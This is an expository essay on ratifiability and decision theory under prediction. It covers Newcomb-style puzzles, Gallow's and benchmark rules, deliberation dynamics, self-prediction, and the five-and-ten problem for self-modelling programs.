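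Chloe at first treats a choice as irrational if the other option would do better in the rounds that the choice leads one to expect. Erica points out that this strict test makes every choice irrational in some games. In one of them, the forecaster puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it does not expect the player to open. If the forecaster is 80% reliable, each door earns an average of $20 in rounds where the other would have earned $80. Chloe is reluctant to say that nobody can play this game rationally. Under the graded rule, she can say that either door is acceptable, since both have a degree of −60. By the end of the dialogue, she has concluded that a player's rationality should be judged by how much wealth she creates in the long run, not how much she ends up with. People who judge rationality by final wealth will reject this conclusion, but they will also reject two-boxing, which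 most people attracted to ratifiability already accept.

### Three boxes

With three or more options, an option has a different degree of ratifiability against each rival, and these degrees have to be combined somehow. A second puzzle from Pruss shows why the obvious method does not work. That method scores each option by its worst result, comparing it with the best alternative on the assumption that the agent has chosen it. The puzzle arose when a commenter on Pruss's post suggested always taking the best of the ratifiable options.

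| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Take box B | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| Take box C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

If the forecaster is always right, a player who takes A gets $100 but would have got $140 from B. A player who takes B gets $90 but would have got $150 from A. Only C is ratifiable, because a player who takes it gets $1 and would have got nothing from A or B. Scoring each box by its payoff minus that of the best alternative gives −40 for A, −60 for B and +1 for C, so this rule also selects C. A player who follows either rule therefore gets $1, although a player who takes A is sure to get $100.

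To support the intuition against C, Pruss changes the payoffs so that A holds $51 and B holds $50 whenever the forecaster expects either of them, and leaves everything else the same. A is now ratifiable and pays $51 where C pays $1, so even someone who only chooses among ratifiable options should take A. But the change only lowered the payoffs of A and B. If C had been the right choice when its rivals paid more, it should still be the right choice now. Since it isn't, C was never the right choice. A defender of the strict test could reply that the change also removed the player's reason for abandoning A once she had chosen it. That reply is consistent, but the defender has to hold that the player should give up a sure $100 for $1 because B would have paid $140, and that lowering the rivals' payoffs by $40 or more would make A the right choice.

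Barnett's way with larger choices is to keep comparing options two at a time. According to Gallow, who discusses an unpublished draft of the paper, Barnett holds that an agent should prefer X to Y in a large set of options exactly when it would prefer X to Y if it had to choose between those two. It will help to have a name for the gap between the two degrees, so call it the advantage of X over Y:

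N(X, Y) = R(X, Y) − R(Y, X).

In Pruss's three-box game the comparisons come out like this:

| Comparison | Degree of the first | Degree of the second | Advantage of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −40 | −60 | 20 |
| A against C | +100 | +1 | 99 |
| B against C | +90 | +1 | 89 |

A beats both rivals and C loses to both, so the player takes A and gets her $100. C passes the strict test, but only by $1, while A passes by $100 when C is the only alternative. Scoring each box by its worst comparison hid this, because it compared A's shortfall against B with C's $1 advantage over two empty boxes.

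Pairwise comparison also rules out the ten-cent shell in Skyrms's shell game, although that shell is the only ratifiable option. It ranks shell 2 above shell 3, whereas Weirich's rule selects shell 3. If the player's choice is correctly forecast, shell 2 pays $10 and shell 3 pays $20, but she could have won $90 more by switching from shell 2 and $180 more by switching from shell 3. Shell 2 therefore has an advantage of 90 (180 − 90).

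### When the comparisons run in a circle

Pairwise comparison does not always produce a winner. In Gallow's Improvement Cycle example, a player chooses one of three boxes, P, Q and R, and a forecaster predicts the choice. She is right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to make either mistake. If she expects the player to take P, she puts $50 in R. If she expects Q, she puts $150 in P, and if she expects R, she puts $100 in Q. She leaves the other two boxes empty.

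| | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming P | $15 | $10 | $40 |
| Assuming Q | $120 | $10 | $5 |
| Assuming R | $15 | $80 | $5 |

No box is ratifiable, because in each row some other box has a better entry than the one the player assumes she will take. In pairwise comparisons, P has an advantage over Q of 5 − (−110) = 115, Q has an advantage over R of 5 − (−75) = 80, and R has an advantage over P of −10 − (−25) = 15. Someone who follows these comparisons prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, so whichever box she considers taking, she prefers another.

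The circle arises because each comparison uses different beliefs. As the algebra above shows, comparing P with Q gives the option CDT would recommend to someone evenly divided between P and Q. Comparing Q with R gives the option it would recommend to someone evenly divided between Q and R. Nobody can hold both sets of beliefs at once, so there is no reason to expect the comparisons to produce a consistent ranking.

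Barnett recognises that his theory sometimes produces cyclic preferences. Gallow considers such preferences irrational and suspects that they are impossible. A person who prefers P to Q and Q to R is disposed to trade R for Q and then Q for P. Gallow argues that if she knows these two trades are a way of trading R for P, she cannot also be firmly disposed to trade P for R. Even those who find cyclic preferences intelligible need a further rule for choosing a box.

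### Gallow's rule

Gallow's rule comes from his view of what is wrong with EDT. When an agent learns that it has chosen an act, it may also learn how much good the world already contained and how much good the act adds. EDT counts both kinds of news in the act's favour. CDT ignores both, since it uses the agent's beliefs from before the choice. Gallow thinks the agent should ignore the first kind and seek out the second. In Newcomb's problem, the news that the million is in the box is of the first kind, so it is no reason to take one box. Gallow's advantage N(X, Y) measures how much better X's news of the second kind is than Y's.

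For choices among several options, he treats each pairwise preference as a reason whose strength is the size of the advantage. The agent goes through these preferences from strongest to weakest, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In Improvement Cycle, she accepts the preference for P over Q (strength 115) and then the preference for Q over R (strength 80). She discards the preference for R over P (strength 15) because it would complete a cycle, so she chooses P.

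The procedure adapts a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 for elections in which majorities prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Tideman ranked the comparisons by the size of the majority, and Gallow ranks them by the advantage N instead. If the forecaster in Improvement Cycle used $100 every time, all three advantages would be 70, and the agent could discard any one of the three comparisons, with a different winner in each case. Gallow allows her to take any option that wins under some consistent way of breaking the ties, so all three boxes would be permissible.

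### Benchmark theory

Ralph Wedgwood had already built a theory on much the same intuition in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. He wanted to stay as close as possible to CDT while agreeing with Egan about cases like the Psychopath Button, so he combined the probabilities that EDT uses with a different measure of value.

Wedgwood's argument for using those probabilities starts with belief. Consider the sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". Someone's evidence might make it almost certain that this is true of her, but it would be irrational for her to believe it, because it would stop being true as soon as she did. So whether to believe something depends on how probable it is on the assumption that one believes it. Wedgwood thinks that an agent should similarly evaluate each option using the probabilities it would have on the assumption that it chooses that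 option.

The measure of value comes from a conversation in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes that the enemy had not returned in his lifetime, and Gandalf answers that people cannot decide what times they live in, only what to do in them. Wedgwood concludes that an agent should compare its options within each possible state of the world and disregard the fact that some states are better than others. Each state therefore gets a benchmark, and an option's value in that state is the amount by which it exceeds the benchmark or falls short of it. In the notation used so far, with *b*(*k*) for the benchmark in state *k*, the score of an option is

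B(X) = Σ_k C(k | X) · [V(X, k) − *b*(*k*)].

If there are two options and the benchmark is their average, the amount in square brackets is half the difference between them, and B(X) is half of R(X, Y). In Newcomb's problem, for example, two-boxing scores +500 and one-boxing scores −500. Gallow credits Barnett with showing that the two theories coincide in such cases.

The theories differ when there are three options. In Pruss's three-box game, the average payoff is $80 when the forecaster expects A, $80 when he expects B and about 33 cents when he expects C.

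| Box | Strict test | Benchmark score, using the average | Gallow's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | 100 − 80 = +20 | First |
| B | Fails | 90 − 80 = +10 | Second |
| C | Passes | 1 − 0.33 = +0.67 | Third |

Both theories recommend A, but the benchmark result depends on using the average. If the benchmark in each state were the payoff of the best available option, A would score −40, B −60 and C 0, and the theory would recommend C, the box with a dollar in it. The intuition that an agent should compare options only within a state does not determine which benchmark to use, and in this game the choice makes a difference of $99.

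### Dependence on the other options

Adding an option also changes the average. Suppose the game includes a second box just like B, and the forecaster does not distinguish between the two in his prediction. The average payoff is now $95 when he expects A and $82.50 when he expects one of the B boxes. A's score drops to +5 and B's to +7.5, so the player should now take one of the B boxes. It is hard to see why adding a duplicate of the box she had rejected should make that box the better choice.

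Gallow's rule avoids this problem. A's advantage over each B box is still 20, and neither B box has an advantage over the other, so A still ranks first. Gallow proves that adding or removing a duplicate never changes which of the other options his rule permits. CDT does not have this property if agents begin by treating all their options as equally likely. In the fairy godmother's game, such an agent would go to Damascus if there were one road to each city. With five equally good roads to Aleppo, she would begin five-sixths confident of going there, so CDT would recommend Aleppo.

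Options that nobody would choose can also distort an average. If we add a fourth box to Pruss's original three, one that pays nothing and fines the player $300 if the forecaster expected her to take B, it is never better than C and sometimes much worse. Yet it lowers the average when the forecaster expects B to −$15, which raises B's score to +105, overtaking A's score of +40.

A benchmark theorist can deal with this example by discarding weakly dominated acts before calculating the average. An act is weakly dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wedgwood's theory excludes such acts, but Bassett (2015) argues in *A critique of benchmark theory* that the exclusion lacks a motivation and threatens to conflict with game theory. To illustrate the conflict, suppose two players each choose left or right, and both win a prize only if both choose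 left. If both choose right, neither could gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though right is weakly dominated for each player.

Bassett also argues that benchmark theory is committed both to accepting and to rejecting the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the others. The two extra boxes suggest how this could happen. The box with the fine is presumably ignored because a hopeless option should not affect the ranking of A and B, but the duplicate of B, which no option dominates, does affect it. Bassett adds a counterexample of his own to the theory's recommendations.

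Gallow's rule avoids the problem with duplicates, but it too violates the independence principle. In Improvement Cycle, the agent ranks P above R when Q is available. If someone removes Q without changing the forecaster's habits, only the preference for R over P remains, and she takes R. Any rule that agrees with Barnett's verdicts on pairs must either allow this kind of reversal or produce cyclic preferences, because a ranking of all three boxes has to reverse at least one of those verdicts. Barnett keeps the comparisons independent and accepts cyclic preferences, whereas Gallow gives up independence to avoid them.

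Gallow can guarantee only that an option with an advantage over every alternative comes first, and that an option to which every alternative has an advantage comes last. He uses a game called the Frustrator to show that CDT doesn't guarantee even this. Box C always holds $40. If the forecaster, who is 80% reliable, expects the player to take A, she puts $100 in B, and if she expects B, she puts $100 in A. If she expects C, she puts $40 in each of A and B. No box is ratifiable. A player who takes C expects to miss only $2 by not taking A, whereas a player who takes A expects to miss $26 by not taking C, so C has an advantage of 24 over A and, by symmetry, over B. CDT would also recommend C if the player had to choose between just C and A, or just C and B, and thought herself equally likely to take either box. But when all three boxes are available, CDT never recommends C, whatever the player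 expects to do, because at least one of A and B always has an expected value of $42 or more.

### Choosing a dominated act

Strangely, Gallow's rule sometimes permits an act even though another would be better whatever the forecast. He defends this with a case devised by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. A forecaster puts $100 in whichever of two boxes, black or white, she does not expect the player to point to. If he points with his left hand, she is always right. If he points with his right hand, she is right only half the time, but he must pay a small fee, say $1.

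| | Money in the white box | Money in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | −$1 | $99 |
| White, right hand | $99 | −$1 |

Pointing to a box with the right hand costs $1 more than pointing to the same box with the left, wherever the money is. But a player who uses his left hand always gets nothing, while one who uses his right averages $49. Gallow's rule recommends the right hand. The reasons to prefer black with the right hand to white with the left, and white with the right hand to black with the left, each have a strength of 98. The reasons to prefer the left hand for a given box have a strength of only 2. All four preferences together would form a cycle, so the rule discards the weaker two.

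If benchmark theory discards dominated acts first, it gives a different verdict from Gallow's rule here. That step eliminates both right-handed options and leaves the two left-handed ones tied, so the player points with his left hand and wins nothing. The case therefore strengthens Bassett's complaint about excluding dominated acts, at least for people who share Spencer and Wells's judgement that using the right hand is more rational.

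Gallow expects many causal decision theorists to see the violation of dominance as a defect. He replies that under his rule an agent always has some reason to prefer a dominating act, and that this reason is overridden only when it forms part of a circle with stronger ones. He also imagines God inviting a person to name any whole number and then giving her that many days in heaven. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better. Gallow concludes that a fault shared by every option cannot rule any of them out, so being dominated cannot by itself make an option impermissible. The comparison is only partly convincing, because every option in the heaven case is dominated, whereas here two of the four are not. But for each of the four, the player has some reason to prefer a different option, and for Gallow that is the fault that matters.

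A defender of the strict test could also avoid grading the options that fail it, by saying that when no option passes, a rational agent does not settle on any of them. Schwarz had assumed that the agent should then be in a stable state of indecision, where no option looks better than remaining in that state. But *Decision problems without equilibria* describes problems in which no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz was unsure what to recommend in them, and wondered whether the answer would also be a reason to relax the ratifiability requirement. A graded rule avoids this difficulty, because an agent can calculate one option's advantage over another even if its deliberation has no stable end point.

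## What should an agent do when predicting itself changes its advice?

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the man in Death in Damascus has reason to leave while he expects to stay, and to stay once he expects to leave. The graded rule avoids this by ignoring how likely he thinks he is to go to each city. Skyrms instead keeps those expectations and asks where they would settle if he kept revising them. In the model from Skyrms's 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, the agent starts with a credence about which option it will choose and uses it to calculate every option's causal expected utility. It then becomes more confident that it will choose the better options, and calculates again.

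### Deliberation step by step

How far the agent's confidence moves each time depends on an update rule. *Dynamic Deliberation*, a paper about the book, describes its two main rules. The Darwin dynamics comes from evolutionary game theory, and the Nash dynamics adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Schwarz's online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), uses the Nash version. The agent compares each option with the status quo, which is the average expected utility of the options, weighted by its credences that it will choose them. An option's covetability, Cov, is the amount by which its expected utility exceeds the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The new credence in option A is

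P′(A) = [k × P(A) + Cov(A)] / [k + the sum of Cov over all options]

where k is a constant. The larger k is, the more slowly the agent changes its mind.

In the version of Death in Damascus where dying is less bad in Aleppo, let *q* be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Death is always right, so *q* is also his credence that Death is in Aleppo. As before, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5*q* and Damascus 10*q*. Suppose *q* starts at 0.5 and *k* is 5. Aleppo is worth 7.5, Damascus 5 and the status quo 6.25, so Aleppo's covetability is 7.5 − 6.25 = 1.25. His new credence is (5 × 0.5 + 1.25) / (5 + 1.25) = 0.6.

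| Step | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 6.85 | 6.30 | 0.644 |
| 4 | 0.644 | 6.78 | 6.44 | 0.653 |

His credence keeps rising towards two thirds, where both cities are worth 6.67 and he has no reason to revise it again. If he revises it too quickly, he never gets there. With k at 1, his credence jumps from 0.5 to 0.78, then to 0.34 and 0.84, and he ends up alternating between about 0.24 and 0.87. Skyrms accepts that a deliberator who doesn't look ahead may fail to reach a decision in some problems.

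It is not obvious why the man's confidence should change. Schwarz asks why discovering that an option is better should count as evidence that one will choose it. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, answers that it does for an agent who believes she is free and acts on her preferences. If she thought that shooting was her best option but that she probably wouldn't shoot, her beliefs about herself would conflict.

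An agent that revises its confidence about what it will do must also choose how to revise its other beliefs. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, compares two methods in the Murder Lesion, where a brain lesion inclines people to shoot and makes them miss. In this version, 70% of people with the lesion have the nerve to shoot, as do 10% of people without it. If an assassin holds fixed what shooting would indicate about her brain, she settles at 60% confidence that she will shoot. If she instead holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, she settles at 40%. Joyce prefers the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first. Under both methods, she ends up thinking it 50% likely that she has the lesion, which makes shooting and refraining equally good given the payoffs in this example.

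### Why wait for the advice to settle?

Egan's objection to CDT assumes that an agent should act on the expected utilities it starts with. In Joyce's 2012 version of the Murder Lesion, the assassin initially thinks there is a 20% chance that she has the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and refraining is worth 0. Egan concludes that CDT requires her to shoot.

Joyce replies that CDT requires the agent to evaluate her acts by her current beliefs, but to act on that evaluation only if those beliefs include all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. He compares her to a blackjack player who has not looked at one of her cards. The player may calculate that she has a 40% chance of already having at least 17, so taking another card is the better bet. But she would be foolish to act on this when she could look at the card for free.

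The assassin's preference for shooting is evidence of the same kind. Once she notices it, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. Her deliberation can end only when noticing her preferences no longer changes her beliefs. In this version, that happens when she is 25% confident that she has the lesion, at which point shooting and refraining both have an expected utility of 0. CDT then permits either option, but she still has to choose one.

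### Arntzenius: the credences are the decision

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes a standard of rationality that a person fails if she can tell in advance that she will wish she had decided differently. He argues that people should trust the judgement of a friend who shares their values and starting beliefs but has learned more. An agent's later self is usually in that position.

He thinks evidential decision theory (EDT) fails this standard even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the opaque box contains $10 or nothing, the other box contains $1, and the forecaster is 90% reliable. Before seeing the contents, a follower of EDT values taking only the opaque box at $9 and taking both at $2. But she knows that once she sees inside, she will prefer to take both, whatever she sees. CDT passes here because a two-boxer will not change her mind. But it fails in Egan's Psychopath Button, where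 someone gains a reason not to press the button as soon as she decides to press it.

Arntzenius's solution is a mixed decision, which is the set of credences an agent has about what it will do when it finishes deliberating. The man in Death in Damascus makes one by ending his deliberation two thirds confident that he will go to Aleppo. Arntzenius does not mean that the man should toss a weighted coin. People rarely have a suitable device, and a person who did would face a different problem, with every setting of the device as an extra option. On this view, if several sets of credences are stable, the agent should have the one with the highest expected utility.

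Arntzenius admits that this is odd, because it makes decision theory a theory of what agents should believe about their acts, not of what they should do. Schwarz objects because he wants a theory that could serve as instructions for building an ideal agent, and such an agent needs to know what to do even when no act is ratifiable. The view also makes more depend on how agents update their beliefs. An assassin who ends up 60% confident of shooting has made a different decision from one who ends up 40% confident, though neither thinks shooting is better than refraining.

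Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. He tentatively favours Joyce's view. Joyce points out that randomising often would not help. If the assassin lets a coin decide, that is no evidence about her brain, so her credence that she has the lesion does not change. At 30%, with the 2009 payoffs, shooting is worth 4 and refraining 0, so shooting outright is better than tossing the coin. A coin toss can be ratifiable when the agent faces a forecaster who responds to her probabilities, but a lesion does not respond to them.

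### Joyce: any remaining option is permissible

Under Joyce's rule, the agent may pick any option that still has positive probability when deliberation reaches equilibrium, or any mixture of such options. The man may go to either city, since at that point he considers them equally good. His final credence of two thirds measures how strongly he is motivated to go to Aleppo, but it does not make Aleppo the better choice.

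The Psychopath Button is a hard case for Joyce's rule. With the figures used earlier, Paul's deliberation stops changing his confidence when he is 10% confident he is a psychopath and about 9.6% confident he will press. Both options are then worth 0, so the rule permits him to press, although most people think he clearly shouldn't.

One of Joyce's replies is that such intuitions are unreliable. Psychologists have found that people often favour the status quo irrationally, and refraining looks like the status quo. To test this, he changes the Murder Lesion so that the despot is on his way to kill ten innocent people. He suggests that some people become less comfortable with refraining when it means letting the ten die.

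Joyce's main reply concerns regret. Someone about to eat a hot pepper should put it down if an expert warns her that she will deeply regret it, because the warning gives her new information about what eating it would be like. Paul knows that he will regret either pressing or refraining, and he has already taken both facts into account. Once his deliberation settles, he thinks there is a 10% chance that pressing would be a mistake that leaves him 90 worse off, and a 90% chance that refraining would be a mistake that leaves him 10 worse off. The expected loss is 9 either way. Joyce argues that if Paul rejected pressing because it is unratifiable, he would be counting the same consideration twice.

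The graded rule uses the same information but weights it differently. If Paul presses, he will think that pressing lost him 85, and if he refrains, he will think that refraining lost him 9. Joyce in effect multiplies each loss by Paul's credence that he will make that choice, which gives 0.096 × 85 and 0.904 × 9, or about 8.1 in both cases. The graded rule counts the two losses equally, so Paul should refrain.

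Joyce's weights always balance when two options are still under consideration, because deliberation stops only when the weights balance. His rule therefore cannot favour one of the options, however unequal the losses are. He accepts this even for an assassin who would be more than 99.9% sure, once she had decided to shoot, that she had the lesion. He says that nearly everyone who shoots in that case misses, but nearly everyone who refrains gives up an excellent chance to remove the despot. This answer is consistent with his theory, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that what Paul would learn by pressing is itself a strong reason not to press. Joyce responds that Paul cannot have that information until he has irrevocably decided.

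### Where deliberation starts

Death in Damascus has only one resting point, so a cautious deliberator ends up there wherever he starts. In other problems, the outcome depends on where he starts. Pruss describes a nearly perfect predictor who puts $100 in whichever of two boxes, A or B, he expects the player to take. The player has evidence that he is 75% likely to take A, perhaps because 75% of people like him do. Taking A costs $10, and taking B is free.

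Given the player's present credences, A is worth about 75 − 10 = $65 and B about $25, so CDT recommends paying the fee. Pruss thinks this is a mistake, because the player is nearly certain to find $100 in whichever box he takes. The graded rule also favours B. If the player assumes he will take B, he expects about $100 from it and a loss of about $10 from A, so B has a degree of ratifiability of about 110, compared with about 90 for A.

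Further deliberation does not correct the mistake. If the player's credence that he will take A is *q*, A is worth 100*q* − 10 and B is worth 100(1 − *q*), so A looks better whenever *q* is above 55%. Under the Nash dynamics with k at 10, his credence rises from 75% to 87.5%, then to 93%, and approaches certainty. If he had started at 50%, he would have moved towards B and saved the fee. Joyce's requirement to use all the available evidence makes no difference, because a player who is sure he will take A is also nearly sure that B is empty.

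In a comment on Pruss's post, Schwarz recommends ignoring any prior evidence about one's choice and choosing the best equilibrium. Taking A and taking B are both ratifiable, and B leaves the player with $10 more, so he should take B. Arntzenius prefers the stable credences with the highest utility, which also leads to B. In Newcomb's problem, the only equilibrium is taking both boxes, so Schwarz's advice still agrees with CDT.

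Pruss replied with the three-box puzzle described earlier, in which the only ratifiable box contains $1. But Schwarz had argued in an earlier post that being undecided can also be an equilibrium. If the player is 60% inclined towards A and 40% towards B, he expects $120 from either box and nothing from C. On that view, the best equilibrium is being undecided between A and B, so Schwarz's advice does not lead the player to choose C.

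Schwarz finds the jump hard to justify. In Skyrms's model, the agent changes its beliefs only in response to evidence, but an agent that jumps to an equilibrium because it is the best one changes them for a different sort of reason. In the fee case this seems harmless, since taking B is much stronger evidence about a nearly perfect predictor than the habits of similar people are.

Schwarz's advice to go to the best equilibrium can also conflict with the graded rule, although the fee case supports both. Suppose that A always contains $60, while B contains $100 if the forecaster expects the player to take B and nothing otherwise. A player who starts evenly divided values A at $60 and B at $50, so he moves towards A and ends up with $60. The degrees of ratifiability also favour A, by 60 to 40. If he followed Schwarz's advice, he would take B and collect $100, which is $40 more than he gets by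 following the graded rule.

### When uncertainty is punished

All three proposals allow deliberation to end in uncertainty about what to do, but that uncertainty may have consequences of its own. Skyrms values a state of indecision at the average of its options' expected utilities, which is 6.67 for the man who is two thirds confident of going to Aleppo. Schwarz points out that this is wrong if Death can also foresee how the indecision will end. Death then meets the man in whichever city he goes to, so the man gets 5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3.33. But because he doesn't know where Death is, firmly deciding on either city still looks worth 6.67. He would therefore rather decide than stay undecided, but as soon as he decides, the other city looks better.

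Schwarz makes the problem worse by supposing that Death is right 60% of the time about people who decide firmly and 100% of the time about people who remain undecided, so a man who decides on a city has a 40% chance of surviving and an undecided man has none. But neither decision is ratifiable, because a man who has decided on one city thinks he would have a 60% chance in the other.

Arntzenius could reply that a mixed decision is only a set of credences, not a mental state that some chancy process turns into an act. Schwarz therefore adds Death's sister, who watches the man and kills him if he ends up unsure what he will do. Arntzenius does exclude some cases of this kind, in which a predictor's response changes abruptly with the agent's credences, because he thinks physical laws are probably continuous and would not allow such a predictor. He needs the exclusion to guarantee that a resting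 point exists. In Schwarz's case, the man can reach a resting point by balancing his credences perfectly between the two cities, but he will die if he does, and Schwarz asks whether he should want to reach it.

A commenter, whom Schwarz calls Dmitri, replies that there is always an equilibrium, however the options are defined. If indecision is listed as a third option that always ends in death, the unique equilibrium gives it no probability and gives each city a probability of one half. But an agent with those probabilities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Dmitri concludes that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agrees, but he still thinks that a theory that recommends indecision must account for any punishment for it.

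He considers whether, in such cases, every choice is irrational, decision theory does not apply, or it is indeterminate which choices are permissible. He is tempted to say that the man should simply choose a city, since each has the same defect and remaining undecided is much worse. But that reasoning may also apply when a ratifiable option is available. In another of his examples, the god Dionysos will put a traveller through a mildly unpleasant orgy in Aleppo or Damascus if he expects to find him there. In a third city, Homs, the traveller would be savagely tortured. Going to Homs is nevertheless ratifiable, because Dionysos fills the other two cities with poison gas if he expects the traveller to go there.

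| | Forecast: Aleppo | Forecast: Damascus | Forecast: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable city, though going there seems crazy. Schwarz can imagine defending that choice the way two-boxers defend theirs, but he can also imagine allowing the traveller to choose one of the other two cities. Dmitri would decide by how much good each choice does. A traveller who goes to Homs is 5 better off than he would have been elsewhere, while one who goes to Aleppo is 9 better off than he would have been in Homs. If the gas were worth −30 rather than −25, the traveller who goes to Homs would be 10 better off, and Dmitri would choose Homs instead.

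### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce assume that an agent can have a credence about what it will choose while it is still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that such credences have any place in deliberation. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak thesis excludes only certainty, meaning that a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis excludes every probability, so she cannot even think herself 70% likely to go to Aleppo.

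Spohn's 1977 argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that a person's credences show in the bets she would accept. Suppose act A is worth 8 to her and act B is worth 10. She should accept a bet that costs 6 and pays 9 if she does A, and then do A, because she will have 8 + 3 = 11. She should refuse a bet that costs 2 and pays 3 if she does A, because doing A would give her only 8 + 1 = 9. The two bets have the same odds, so her answer depends on the size of the gain and not on how likely she thinks A is. On this argument, she has no betting rate for A and therefore no credence in it.

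Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering a person who prefers *a* to *b*. If someone offers her a bet on *a*, she can make sure of winning by doing what she already prefers, so she should pay any price up to the full prize. If her betting rate measures her credence, she is certain that she will do *a*. But then *b* is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to choose. Levi concludes that principles of choice would never rule out an available option, because the only available options would be those the agent was going to choose anyway. He thinks that credences about one's own choice are useless in deliberation, though not incoherent, and that an agent cannot use them to calculate expected utilities.

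Rabinowicz objects that Levi measures the wrong thing, because a person may be willing to do *a* and bet on it as a package without being willing to make the bet on its own. If she has any doubt that she will do *a*, and the bet can at best break even, she may well decline it. Levi replies that there is no room for doubt if doing *a* and betting on it is an option she controls. He says a bet on its own belongs to a situation where she is predicting, not deliberating. His argument depends heavily on the link between betting and belief, but a person's willingness to bet on something she can bring about is a poor measure of how likely she thought it was before anyone offered the bet.

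Joyce makes a related criticism in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), arguing that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. He thinks agents need beliefs about their own decisions to see themselves as free, since a person who regards an act as up to her must believe that deciding on it will bring it about. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), answers the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for credences about one's options. Vavova summarises him as arguing that the thesis conflicts with mainstream views in epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

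Predicting an act differs from deciding on it, even if both are possible. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She can predict that she will go for a walk, but she hasn't decided to. If she had decided, she would also have had a view of her future, but she would have based it on her reasons for walking rather than on evidence that she would walk. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price think that some of the dispute is about words such as "credence", but they defend what they regard as a valid core of the thesis.

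The answer matters more for some rules than for others. The ratifiability test and the graded rule require only conditional credences, such as how likely Death is to be in Aleppo if the man goes there. Rabinowicz argues that an agent could have these without having any credence about its act. Skyrms's process and Joyce's rule do need a credence about the act. Ordinary CDT also needs one in Death in Damascus, at least when Death is always right, because any credence about where Death is waiting is then also a credence about where the man will go. If Levi is right, the man can still work out that neither city is ratifiable, but he cannot reason his way to being two thirds confident that he will go to Aleppo.

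## How can an artificial agent contain a model of itself?

Philosophers can argue about whether a person has credences about her own choice while making it. The question is more concrete for a computer program, because a programmer can give it a copy of its own source code. With that code and unlimited time, a deterministic program seems able to work out what it will do before it does it.

A program can't predict its own output by running a copy of itself, because the copy would run another copy, and so on without end. No other method can work for every program. If a procedure could always predict a program's output, someone could write a program that used the procedure to predict itself and then returned a different output. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same difficulty in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match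 and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other correctly, no pair of moves is possible, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched.

Size is another obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent inside its environment cannot model that environment in full detail, because the model would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself. The paper contrasts such agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and plans the best actions given its observations. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

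### The five-and-ten problem

Even a successful self-prediction can cause trouble. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant model this with two short programs that have access to each other's code. The universe program pays out the amount the agent takes. The agent program spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

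One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. With enough time, the agent's search will find it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will then take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent will not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
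4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
5. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.
6. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has not made a logical mistake. P is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. Thinking for longer would not help, since the argument applies only if the agent searches long enough to find the proof. If the agent instead checks proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first that shows what both actions lead to, it takes the $10 in this simple case. But Demski and Garrabrant note that such spurious proofs can also be short, and may be the shortest available when the universe program is harder to analyse.

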